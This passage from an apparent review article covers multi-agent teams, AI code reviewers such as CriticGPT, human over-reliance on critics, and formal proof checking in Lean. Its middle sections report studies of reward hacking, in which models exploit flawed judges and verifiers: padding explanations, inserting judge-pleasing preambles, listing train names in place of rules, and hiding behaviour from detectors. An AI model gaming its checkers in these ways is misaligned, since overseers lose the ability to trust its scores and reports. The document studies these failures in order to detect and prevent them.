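| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |
| Software issues | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |

Debating teams gained 75% on financial analysis, 9% on web research and 6% on office tasks, but lost 42% on planning. Across all tasks and team types, the average change was close to zero.

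Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can study company filings while another reads news about regulation and a third looks at operations. In the Minecraft tasks, however, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the object in three turns. The centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

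Kim, Gu and colleagues conclude that teams bring little benefit once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The evidence for this threshold is weaker than they suggest. In their statistical model, the effect had a p-value (the probability of a pattern at least this strong if there were no real effect) of 0.004, but this rose to 0.105 once they allowed for the similarity of results from the same benchmark.

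### What the error factors measure

The study's best-known figures are its "error amplification" factors, which are 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for debating agents, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 for the team with a coordinator. The factor of 17.2 cannot mean 17 times as many wrong answers, because the single agent already failed on about 53% of tasks.

The factors instead estimate how much extra work comes from failures of coordination, based on the tokens in the agents' records. A separate measure compares failure rates directly:

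task-level factor = (team's failure rate) / (single agent's failure rate)

Based on the study's overall success rates, this ratio is 63.0/53.4, or about 1.18, for independent agents and 53.7/53.4, or about 1.01, for the team with a coordinator. The coordinator therefore prevented the additional failures seen with independent agents, but on average the team was no more reliable than one agent.

Even as a measure of extra work, the factor of 17.2 is hard to interpret. Kim, Gu and colleagues report no coordination failures for independent agents, which have nothing to coordinate, yet these agents have the highest factor. The factor also did not predict success by itself once the statistical model included the other measures. Because the independent agents never voted, the factor does not show how well a vote would have contained their errors.

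Agents working alone failed to use information they had already established in about 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 8.3% for agents with a coordinator. Omissions are hard for a checker to detect, so a coordinator that collects all the findings may be valuable for that reason alone.

### Where a team has beaten one model

In these studies, teams beat a single agent most clearly in financial analysis, though the token budgets may not have been fully equal. Kim, Gu and colleagues say they matched the total number of reasoning tokens. But their figures for successes per 1,000 tokens imply that debating teams used nearly three times as many tokens as the single agent, so the match probably left out some of the communication between agents.

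Teams also helped some newer models with web research. The best of four team types raised Gemini 3.0 Pro's success rate from 36% to 50%, but GPT-5.2's only from 45% to 48%. Picking the best type after seeing the results probably inflates these gains somewhat.

When Tran and Kiela corrupted the context by replacing 70% of its tokens with random ones, a team that worked through the question in steps also did better than a single model with the same thinking budget. The single model did better when the corruption was mild. They ran this test on only one model, Qwen3-30B.

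Debate has also occasionally beaten voting. *MADIAVE* (2025) had GPT-4o infer product attributes that were not stated. With ten calls for each method, debate was right 87.9% of the time and a majority vote 86.7%. Debate probably used more computation, though, because debaters also had to read earlier answers.

Yang and colleagues found a large gain from discussion in competition mathematics, but that result doesn't belong on this list because the budgets were far from equal.

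### Tokens, delay and blame

The cost of reading grows quickly with the size of a panel. If n models each write L tokens per round and read everything the others wrote, then

tokens read per round = n(n − 1)L

Three models read 6L tokens per round, while seven read 42L. In a plain vote, the models read none of one another's answers.

Votes are also faster, because all the models can answer at the same time. In a debate, each round can't start until the slowest model has finished the previous one. Ferreira and colleagues' debates took 1.6 times as long as votes with the same number of answers. In the scaling study, a single agent needed about 7 turns per task, a debating team 26 and the hybrid 44.

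Discussion makes it harder to find out which model caused a mistake. After a plain vote, the operator can see which models gave the wrong answer. In a debate, one model may introduce an error, a second may repeat it with a better argument, and the rest may adopt it. The answers from before the discussion show which model made the mistake first, but not why the others accepted it. To find out, the operator could rerun the debate without one of the models, but would have to do so many times because a model's answers vary from run to run.

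## Critics that advise a human reviewer

Some critics only give a person a list of possible faults, and the person decides which ones are real and what to do about them. Code review is the best-studied use. When a developer submits a pull request (PR), a colleague normally reads the proposed changes before they enter the shared code. An AI critic can now comment on the changes too.

An adviser's mistakes have different effects from a filter's. If the adviser misses a fault, the person may still find it and is then no worse off than before. But a person who takes a lack of criticism as approval may look less carefully. An invented fault doesn't block anything, but it takes someone time to find out that it isn't real. A developer interviewed in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) said that people flooded with false alarms start to ignore the feedback and then miss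 the real problems.

### CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI built to help the people who graded ChatGPT's answers for training. CriticGPT received a question and an answer, usually a short program, and returned comments attached to passages quoted from the answer.

Training a critic on ordinary answers is hard because nobody has a list of the faults it should find. OpenAI therefore paid contractors to add subtle bugs to ChatGPT's code and describe each one as if they had caught it in a review. It also asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which it used to train the critic. Raters who knew about a specific bug agreed with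 one another more often on which critique was better.

CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. It had been trained mostly on such bugs, so a fairer test used mistakes that ChatGPT had made on its own. Raters who didn't know who or what had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's to a human's in 62.8% of comparisons. However, ChatGPT's mistakes in this test were fairly easy to find, since a person had already noticed each one.

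CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, and it made invented or trivial complaints much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more of these complaints. To control the balance, OpenAI added a search. It repeatedly forced the model to quote another passage and comment on it, continuing each time from the two versions that the reward model scored highest. From the 28 candidates this produced, it chose the one with the highest value of

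reward model's score + k × number of quoted passages

Suppose a critique with two comments scores 3.0 and one with five comments scores 2.4. If k, the bonus added for each comment, is 0.1, the totals are 3.2 and 2.9, so the short critique ranks higher. If k is 0.3, the totals are 3.6 and 3.9, and the long one ranks higher. OpenAI could therefore make the critic more or less thorough by changing k, without retraining it, but McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would help the graders most.

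They also tested teams, in which a contractor started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. The teams' critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented or trivial faults, though still more than critiques by people alone. Contractors often deleted comments and less often added them, so they contributed mainly by removing CriticGPT's mistakes. In the earlier experiment by Saunders and colleagues, most of the flaws that people reported with a model's help also came directly from its critiques.

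Finding more faults doesn't always lead to better decisions. McAleese and colleagues showed contractors two programs for a hard competition problem, only one of which passed the tests, and gave them 20 minutes to pick the one that passed without running any code. Critiques from an early version of the critic, without the search, made no significant difference to how often they chose correctly. The researchers had sampled many programs to find wrong ones that looked convincing, while the critic had only one attempt at each.

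### OpenAI's code reviewer

CriticGPT could read only the code it was given. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) presents its successor, a reviewer in Codex that can read the whole repository and run code. Repository access helps because the safety of a change often depends on code that the change doesn't touch. Given only the changed lines, GPT-5 found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. When it could also read the repository and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms.

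A critic's recall is the share of real faults it reports, and its precision is the share of its reports that are correct. OpenAI gave up some recall for precision in its code reviewer, because developers stop using a reviewer that is slow or raises too many false alarms. When a checker grades code during training, OpenAI prefers the opposite balance, since no person has to read the false alarms.

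For advice to people, the aim is to make a comment only if its expected benefit is positive:

P × S − V − (1 − P) × F > 0

Here P is the chance that the comment is right, S is the cost it saves if it is, V is the cost of checking it, and F is the damage from a false alarm. Rearranging gives the lowest acceptable chance of being right:

P > (V + F) / (S + F)

Suppose checking a comment takes 15 minutes and a false alarm distracts the reviewer for another 15. A comment about a bug that would later take five hours to fix is worthwhile if it has at least a 10% chance of being right. If the comment would save only half an hour, it needs at least a 67% chance of being right.

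Checking can take much longer than that. Trębacz, in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, recalled being sure a comment on her code was wrong, then finding after an hour's work that it was right. If checking takes an hour, the threshold for the five-hour bug rises to 24%, and the comment that saves half an hour is never worth making. The formula also leaves out false reassurance, because it gives a withheld comment a value of zero even if the author takes the silence to mean the code is fine.

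OpenAI reports that authors change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, but this figure doesn't show how many of the comments are right.

The same underlying model writes and reviews code for Codex. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself, and 46% of those comments lead to a change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written code. They take this as a sign that the reviewer is similarly effective on Codex's own work. But the rate covers only faults that the reviewer noticed, so faults that the model misses both when writing and when reviewing do not lower it.

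A second test has a similar limit. Trębacz and colleagues gave the reviewer different amounts of computation and measured the share of known problems it found. With less computation, that share fell faster on Codex's code than on human code. An earlier AI reviewer had flagged all of these problems and people had then confirmed them, so the test couldn't include faults that both reviewers miss. A better measure would be how often reviewed code later needs a bug fix. OpenAI reports that such fixes have become less common, but gives no figures.

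### What developers do with the comments

Independent researchers have measured responses to AI reviewers in public projects. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, studied 278,790 review conversations and counted how often developers adopted the code a reviewer suggested. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, sampled 54,713 comments and counted how often somebody marked an AI comment as resolved. Their results differ widely from each other and from OpenAI's, partly because each study defines success differently.

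| Source | What counts as success | Rate for AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues | The author changes the code | 52.7% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Somebody marks the comment as resolved | Codex 54.8%, Cursor 67.2%, Copilot 72.9% |
| Zhong and colleagues | The suggested code enters the project | 16.6% |

The last measure understates how useful the comments were. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 AI suggestions that developers had answered but not adopted. Of these, 28.7% were incorrect, but for another 24.0% the developer had fixed the problem in a different way. Cynthia and colleagues use a measure that is too generous, since people can mark a comment as resolved without changing anything. Their paper also gives conflicting dates for its sample.

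Developers adopted 56.5% of the code that human reviewers suggested, more than three times the rate for AI reviewers. Human reviewers' knowledge of the project probably explains part of the gap. Their suggestions that passed on such knowledge, for example about a renamed class, had the highest adoption rate, at 75.8%. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved AI comments and found that in 112 of them the developer defended the code as a deliberate choice. Access to the repository doesn't always help an AI reviewer recognize such choices, because the reasons for them may not be written down there.

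Zhong and colleagues also found that few agents get a review from a different AI. In 94% of the 928 conversations where an AI reviewed AI-written code, the agent was reviewing its own code.

The form of a comment affects whether developers act on it. In the study by Cynthia and colleagues, the best predictor of success was replacement code that the developer could apply directly, while long and complex comments did worse. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, similarly found that short comments with code led to changes more often, as did manually requested reviews. These findings show how to get developers to act on a comment, but not how to help them judge whether it is right. A ready-made fix may also make a wrong comment easier to accept.

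### How many bugs AI reviewers find

These rates don't include the bugs that a reviewer misses. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) measures those misses using 1,000 changes that introduced a bug, taken from the history of 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the change entered the project, and people discovered the other half only later. Each AI reviewer received the project as it stood at the time, without being told that there was a bug, and listed its comments in order of severity. Three judge models then voted on whether any comment described the known bug.

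Claude Opus 5 did best. Its first five comments identified 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed (71.9% overall), at an average cost of about three dollars per review. On 800 cases from two private company repositories, the AI reviewers scored up to 25.5% lower. In those cases, 23% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines alone, compared with 46% in the public projects. Some of the researchers work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub and its Copilot reviewer.

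Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, found only 47.7%. But Opus 5 wrote about six comments per change, compared with about two for Opus 4.6. When only the first comment is counted, the improvement is much smaller, from 36% to 42%. The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms, so it can't show whether the extra comments are worth a developer's time.

Yang and colleagues calculate that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, though no such team took part in the study. They added the bugs that only Opus 5 found to those that people had found without its help. They therefore assume that reviewers would recognise every correct comment and search just as thoroughly with the AI's list in front of them.

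### When people stop looking

A controlled experiment casts doubt on the second assumption. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 faults in small programs and asked 29 developers to review the code. Each developer worked under up to three conditions: without help, with a review by GPT-4, and with a review listing every planted fault, which the researchers presented as automatically generated.

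On average, the GPT-4 reviews identified 42% of the planted faults. Developers who started from these reviews found a median of 50%, the same as developers without help. If they had searched as well as the unaided developers and independently of GPT-4, they would have reached about 71% (42% plus half of the remaining 58%). They mostly stayed on the lines that GPT-4 had flagged, and as a group they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for those without help. This suggests that the reviews narrowed their search, although developers and GPT-4 may also tend to notice the same faults.

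The developers also kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 had raised, much as the testers in Anthropic's study of dangerous commands accepted most of what they read. This added minor issues to their reviews but did not increase the number of serious ones. Even the complete list of faults saved no time, because developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. GPT-4 is an old model and the programs were short, so the numbers may not apply to current tools. A stronger critic would catch more faults, but it might also make people more likely to stop looking for faults themselves.

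A human reviewer who relies too heavily on a critic can do worse than one working alone. Suppose 30 of 100 changes contain a bug. A person alone would catch 15 of them, and a critic that never raises a false alarm catches 12. If the person keeps searching as before and finds half of the remaining 18 bugs, together they catch 21. If the person checks only the critic's comments, together they catch 12. The critic has perfect precision, but about one in five of the changes it passes without comment still has a bug. Developers who learn that a critic's comments are nearly always right may also assume that code it doesn't comment on is correct, but the reliability of that assumption depends on the critic's recall, the share of bugs it catches. Trębacz sees this beginning to happen at OpenAI, where some people treat the AI reviewer's thumbs-up as evidence that code is safe to release.

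A shared critique can also make reviewers less independent and hide disagreement between them, as discussion does in a panel of models. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports that four people rated a research paper 5, 5, 5 and 6 after reading the same AI critique of it. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With one paper and four people, the difference could be due to chance, and agreement doesn't show which ratings were better.

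Tufano and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, showing people the AI's review only after they have submitted their own. This would protect the person's independent search, and reviewers might lose little by waiting, since the automatic reviews in the experiment saved no time. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled and field studies of automation bias (the tendency to defer to an automated system) and of which evidence improves the review of AI-written code. One candidate is a log of the checks that the AI has run, which could at least help a reviewer distinguish a critic that ran the tests and found nothing from one that read only the changed lines.

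## What happens when a model is optimised against its checker

A false acceptance rate is an average over the wrong outputs in a test sample, so it depends on which mistakes the sample contains. Suppose a checker accepts 5% of ordinary mistakes but every output with one unusual flaw. If 5 of every 100 wrong outputs have that flaw, the false acceptance rate is just under 10%. If the generator changes so that half of its wrong outputs have the flaw, the rate rises above 50%, even though the checker hasn't changed.

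Any process that keeps outputs because they score well can cause such a change. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that preferring high scores is enough to make the flaw more common, even if the generator doesn't understand it. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises without the work getting better.

How strongly a model is optimised against its checker depends on the method. Best-of-N can only pick from what the generator already writes. A revision loop also gives the generator the critic's objections, so it can adjust the next draft to them. Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself, so a flaw that earns rewards becomes more common in all its later outputs. The pressure usually rises in that order, but Wahi shows that more pressure doesn't always do more damage. A small change to the outputs can do a lot of harm if it favours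 a flaw that is already common, and a large change may lead to outputs that the checker judges correctly.

### Picking the highest score

If a checker only accepts or rejects answers, drawing more answers to a task doesn't change the share of accepted answers that are right. Picking the highest-scoring answer is riskier, because it favours the answers that the checker overrates most. If 1% of answers have a flaw that always gets the top score, the answer picked will be flawed about 10% of the time when there are 10 to choose from, 63% of the time when there are 100, and almost always when there are 1,000.

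The best-known measurements are by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To measure how far selection moves the outputs away from what the generator normally writes, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each output, this takes the logarithm of its probability after selection divided by its probability before, and then averages over the outputs that selection returns. For best-of-N the result is

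KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

To see why, let u be the share of the generator's outputs that score lower than a given output. Selection multiplies that output's probability by N × u^(N−1). The logarithm of this factor is log N + (N − 1) log u, and the average of log u over the selected outputs is −1/N, which gives the formula. The derivation assumes that outputs never tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is in general only an upper bound. For example, if a generator always writes the same answer, selection doesn't change its output distribution.

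Human ratings would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, used these to pick outputs, and then looked up the large model's score for each pick. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true quality followed

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the small reward model. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. The table shows the curve for invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

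| Outputs to choose from (N) | KL divergence | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

The small model's own score for the chosen output keeps rising throughout the table. Gao and colleagues derived the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 outputs, and it held when they tested it with 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data led to better results. A larger generator gained less from selection, but its true quality peaked at almost the same distance. These curves describe one model's errors as judged by another model, so the exact numbers could differ with human judges.

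Selecting more heavily on a checker's scores lowers quality only when the outputs with the very highest scores are worse than those just below them. If a checker gives every output one point too many, it still ranks them correctly, and more selection does no harm. If its errors are random and normally distributed, high-scoring outputs are less good than their scores suggest, but higher scores still mean better outputs on average. For example, when true quality is also normally distributed and varies as much as the errors, an output that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the point beyond which more selection does harm the "hacking threshold".

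One remedy is to distrust high scores for unusual outputs. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers each score by an amount that depends on how uncertain the score is. On school mathematics problems, accuracy with ordinary best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while accuracy with the penalised scores kept rising.

### Revising until the critic is satisfied

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 improve 23 college application essays. Over five rounds, one copy of the model graded the essay and gave feedback, and another rewrote it. People then graded the essays by the same rubric. With GPT-3.5, the model grader's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The two sets of scores agreed closely only on grammar and punctuation.

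When the same model scored each essay alone, outside the loop, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap between its scores and the human ones was clear when writer and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and statistically insignificant when they saw different numbers. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both copies to misread the rubric in the same way. The judge may also have given essays credit for following its own advice. GPT-4 had a smaller gap, and humans scored its later drafts higher than its earlier ones. Both models are old, and the sample of 23 essays is small.

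Some loops revise a prompt rather than a single answer, so an exploit affects everything the system writes afterwards. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimiser rewrote the instructions for a system that finds defects and explains its findings. The new instructions made the system start every explanation with a fixed preamble full of the judge's favourite terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the paper reports that the system's precision in identifying defects didn't change. Because people can read a changed prompt, such an exploit is easier to find than one in a model's weights.

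Mistaken rejections can also lead the generator to change correct work. *COBALT* (2026) tested models that wrote programs over several rounds with feedback from faulty tests. To succeed, a model with a correct program had to keep it even though it failed the tests. Even the latest models in the study followed the faulty feedback in a considerable number of cases.

### Training with the checker as the reward

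Gao and colleagues saw the same rise and fall when they used their reward models for reinforcement learning. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but in these experiments the penalty had the same effect as stopping the training early and didn't raise the peak.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measured how training changes the false acceptance rate. A small open model, Qwen3-4B, answered school mathematics problems and judged its own answers without a reference solution. Zhou trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected, and used the problems' correct answers only to measure the result.

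| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepted | 72% | 94% |
| Answers that were right | 21% | 20% |
| False acceptance rate | 65% | 91% |

The mistakes themselves had become more convincing, so a more lenient judge was not the whole explanation. When the untrained judge marked both sets of answers on a smaller sample, its false acceptance rate still rose from 65% to 89%. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning at length. When the model could reason at length, the gap between the pass rate and accuracy shrank from 74 points to between 9 and 13, because far fewer answers were wrong. The effect also varies between runs, appearing in three of five with a Gemma model.

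Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied longer answers about medicine and science. A verifier marked each answer against a list of weighted criteria, and the total was the reward. In each subject, two training runs differed only in the verifier. A panel of three frontier models, which had no influence on training, also judged answers against the criteria. On medical answers from the untrained model, the weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of the criteria, and the strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, on 92%.

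On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained under the weak verifier peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained under the strong verifier was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316. The weak model's decline did not show in its verifier's own scores, which were highest at or near the end of training.

Mahmoud and colleagues also examined the criteria that the verifier newly credited from one checkpoint to the next. In the medical run with the weak verifier, all three panel models rejected 39% of these new credits early on and 65% by the end. With the strong verifier, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak verifier typically gave credit when a response met only half of a two-part criterion, or mentioned the right topic without making the required claim. The strong verifier made the same kinds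 of mistakes about a seventh as often.

A better verifier can't fix a poor rubric. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics was for including something, and only 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. When the panel compared medical answers using the rubric, it preferred the model trained under the strong verifier to the untrained one on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. HealthBench also mostly rewards inclusion, so some of the improvement there may also come from answers including more.

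A panel of models can also be wrong, so Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which a program can calculate the true reward. A 4-billion-parameter model explains why a set of rules allowed or blocked an action, citing features such as the user's role, and the program works out which features decided the case. One flawed verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so it didn't penalise irrelevant ones.

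After 150 training steps, that verifier's score reached 0.940, while the true reward on held-out cases had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when only three mattered. The same amount of training with the exact reward raised the true reward to 0.871 on average.

A verifier that checked only the stated decision soon gave every answer full marks, which left the model with almost nothing to learn from. Random errors in the verifier weakened the training, and a language model as judge did no harm. Arunkumar and colleagues could predict the type of effect from a short trial run and two properties of the verifier: how often it gives the worse of two explanations the higher score, and whether it tends to score too high or too low. The model exploited verifiers that scored too high. Such a verifier did some damage in all ten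 repeat runs, but the amount varied and the researchers couldn't explain why.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, also considered how often the generator produces a flaw in the first place. They call the expected number of rewards for a flaw its exposure:

exposure = outputs per training step × share with the flaw × share of those that the judge accepts

Suppose a model produces 256 outputs per training step. A flaw that appears in 2% of them and gets past the judge 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step. A flaw that always gets past the judge but appears in only 0.2% of outputs earns about one reward every two steps. The model should therefore exploit the more common flaw first, even though the judge is better at catching it.

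The model exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs, and each time it started with the flaw with the highest exposure. That flaw also had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 of those 12 runs. All the exploitation happened on hard problems. The training method compares each answer with the others in a group of eight, so a passing answer gets a bonus of about 2.5 if it is the only one to pass, but only about 0.35 if seven pass. Exploiting a flaw therefore brings a much larger bonus on problems where real attempts usually fail.

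Lyu and colleagues had planted these flaws in the model beforehand. When they didn't, the flaws were so rare that the model exploited none within 300 steps. The formula can predict which known flaw a model will exploit first, but it doesn't help with flaws nobody has thought to test.

### Better checkers and more of them

A stricter verifier can remove a particular exploit. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models for a rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones, such as "eastbound trains carry a red car". Some models trained by reinforcement learning, including GPT-5, listed the eastbound trains by name instead. Such a list passes if the verifier tests the rule only on the trains in the question. A stricter verifier gives the trains new names, so that only a real rule works. When Helff and colleagues trained one copy of a model with each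 verifier, the exploit became more frequent under the ordinary verifier but stayed near zero under the stricter one.

General accuracy poorly predicts how well a checker resists exploitation. In Lyu and colleagues' runs on hard problems, the model exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited a judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one. The more accurate judge was more likely to accept planted flaws.

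Developers can also retrain or repair a checker when they find an exploit, much as the DeepSeekMath-V2 team added a second model to check its verifier's criticisms. But the generator may then find another weakness. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), researchers filtered out the simpler tricks a model used on a small judge and added a length-based reward, but these changes led to new tricks. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one flaw in each of four runs, the model exploited another flaw each time.

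A repaired checker can also overfit its test cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge that developers tuned until it agreed with human labels in 80% of cases on a small subset. On the full set, it agreed in 51.9%.

A generator can also learn to exploit several checkers at once. Zhou used judges from three model families to mark the Qwen model's answers, and counted an answer as accepted only if all three passed it. The three judges accepted 44% of its wrong answers before training and 65% after, although only the Qwen judge was used in training. When all three judges together supplied the reward, the figure rose from 41% to 73%. If every judge tends to accept answers that look more plausible, voting among them will not stop the most plausible mistakes.

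Changing the judge's procedure worked much better. When told to recalculate the answer, the judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only 1%. Zhou also had the judge solve the problem without seeing the answer, and used its verdict as the training reward. The false acceptance rate then stayed close to zero.

This works only if the judge can solve the problem, and Qwen3-4B could solve 93% of these problems. When judges chose among 16 programs, committing to an answer first made an 8-billion-parameter judge more reliable but a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly less reliable, because most of the smaller judge's own solutions were wrong. The procedure also needs a final answer that software can match, so it doesn't yet work for essays or research reports.

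### Checkers kept out of training

Even with these remedies, a developer needs to know whether the model is exploiting the checker. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the training record can't show this in general. A fixed verifier can give exactly the same verdicts in a case where every accepted answer is right and a case where some are wrong. Training uses only the verdicts, so it produces the same record in both cases, and any alarm based on that record goes off equally often. Telling the cases apart requires additional information about which answers are correct. In an experiment with a language model, the verifier's reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on audits of some accepted answers reversed the trend.

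Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They measured how much more likely the model was to produce its rubric-guided answers with the rubric in its instructions than without it. In all four main runs, this gap stopped closing within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The sign could help in deciding when to stop training, but Moya and colleagues' result means no such sign can be reliable in every case.

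The more dependable approach is to keep a second checker out of training and compare the two scores. If the training score rises but the held-out score doesn't, the model is probably exploiting the training checker. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) does this for code with two sets of tests, one of which is hidden and doesn't affect the score. A program counts as gaming if it scores at least 0.8 but fails the hidden tests. These tests have to be detailed enough to reveal a difference, and the study excluded three tasks whose hidden tests were too coarse.

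A held-out checker can share the training checker's blind spots. After Zhou trained a model against three judges, a fourth judge not used in training accepted 85% of the model's wrong answers, up from 56%. That judge came from the same family as the generator. In the dialogue study, by contrast, the tricks that fooled the small judge worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5. Exact answers, hidden tests and expert review are safer checks than another model that judges by how convincing an answer looks.

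Held-out checkers also lose some of their independence when developers use them to make choices. A team that trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the best held-out score is running best-of-20 on that checker. This applies much weaker optimisation pressure than training does, but the pressure adds up if the team does it repeatedly.

A model that detects harmful behaviour can be used to train another model against that behaviour or to test whether the training worked, but using it for both makes the test less reliable. A clean result may mean that the behaviour has stopped, or only that the detector misses the remaining cases. A model that loses reward whenever the detector catches it may also learn to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it.

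In Zhou's figures, the judge's approval became much weaker evidence that an answer was right. Before training, the judge accepted about 96% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones, so its approval multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about 1.5. After training, it accepted 96% of right answers and 91% of wrong ones, so its approval multiplied the odds by only 1.07.

A developer with one excellent checker must choose between using it for training and keeping it for evaluation. A weaker checker's mistakes are easier for the model to exploit during training, but training against the best checker leaves only weaker ones to evaluate the result. Human review can ease this problem because evaluation takes far fewer labels than training. By checking 300 randomly chosen outputs that the checker accepted, experts can estimate the share that are wrong to within about 6 percentage points.

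## What a combined system can be shown to guarantee

A guarantee is a claim together with the assumptions it depends on. "The filter stops harmful outputs" isn't a guarantee, because it states no conditions. "If tomorrow's requests resemble the ones in the test, the system will probably fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them" is closer, because a reader can ask whether the condition holds. The strongest guarantees come from checkers that can't accept a wrong output, followed by theorems about how models interact, and then by bounds from a test set.

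### Proofs that Lean accepts

A checker is sound if it never accepts a wrong output. Lean comes close. Its kernel, a small program, checks each step of every proof against fixed rules of logic, whether a mathematician or an unreliable model wrote the proof. A generator can therefore submit thousands of attempts without making a false acceptance more likely.

A proof that Lean accepts establishes the formal statement only if Lean's kernel has no bugs and the proof adds no unproved assumptions. Even then, the formal statement may not mean what its author intended, and this is the most likely problem. Goldbach's conjecture, unproved since 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If somebody mistakenly defined "prime" to include every odd number, Lean would accept an easy proof, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number (100 = 1 + 99). The proof would be valid,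 but it wouldn't be about primes. Software specifications can go wrong in the same way. If a specification requires only that the output be a sorted list, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

Models often make mistakes of this kind. *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that translates claims from theoretical computer science into Lean. Nearly all of its translations of 143 claims compiled, meaning that Lean could read them as well-formed statements, but only about 57% to 62% also kept the original meaning.

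In Turing Agent, a language model compares the main statement and its definitions with the original text before other agents start on the proof. The statement then stays fixed, so the agents can't make their task easier by changing the claim. But the model can make mistakes in this comparison, and a mistake undermines everything Lean verifies afterwards. If a trusted formal version of the claim already exists, software can instead try to prove each version from the other. Success shows that the two are equivalent, but failure may only mean that the search was too short.

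Ju and colleagues point out that once a Lean proof compiles, a person only has to check the top-level statement and the definitions behind it. They cite Gauss, a system that produced about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify the proofs of the best sphere packings in 8 and 24 dimensions. A mathematician can trust the result without reading most of those lines.

Lean certifies the theorem, but not the prose proof it was formalized from, so a journal would still need a referee to check whether the written argument is complete. When Ju and colleagues' formal agent translated the proof of Anderson's problem, it filled substantial gaps in the prose proof and in the papers that proof cited. Chen and colleagues' agents sometimes chose a different mathematical construction because it made the remaining steps easier.

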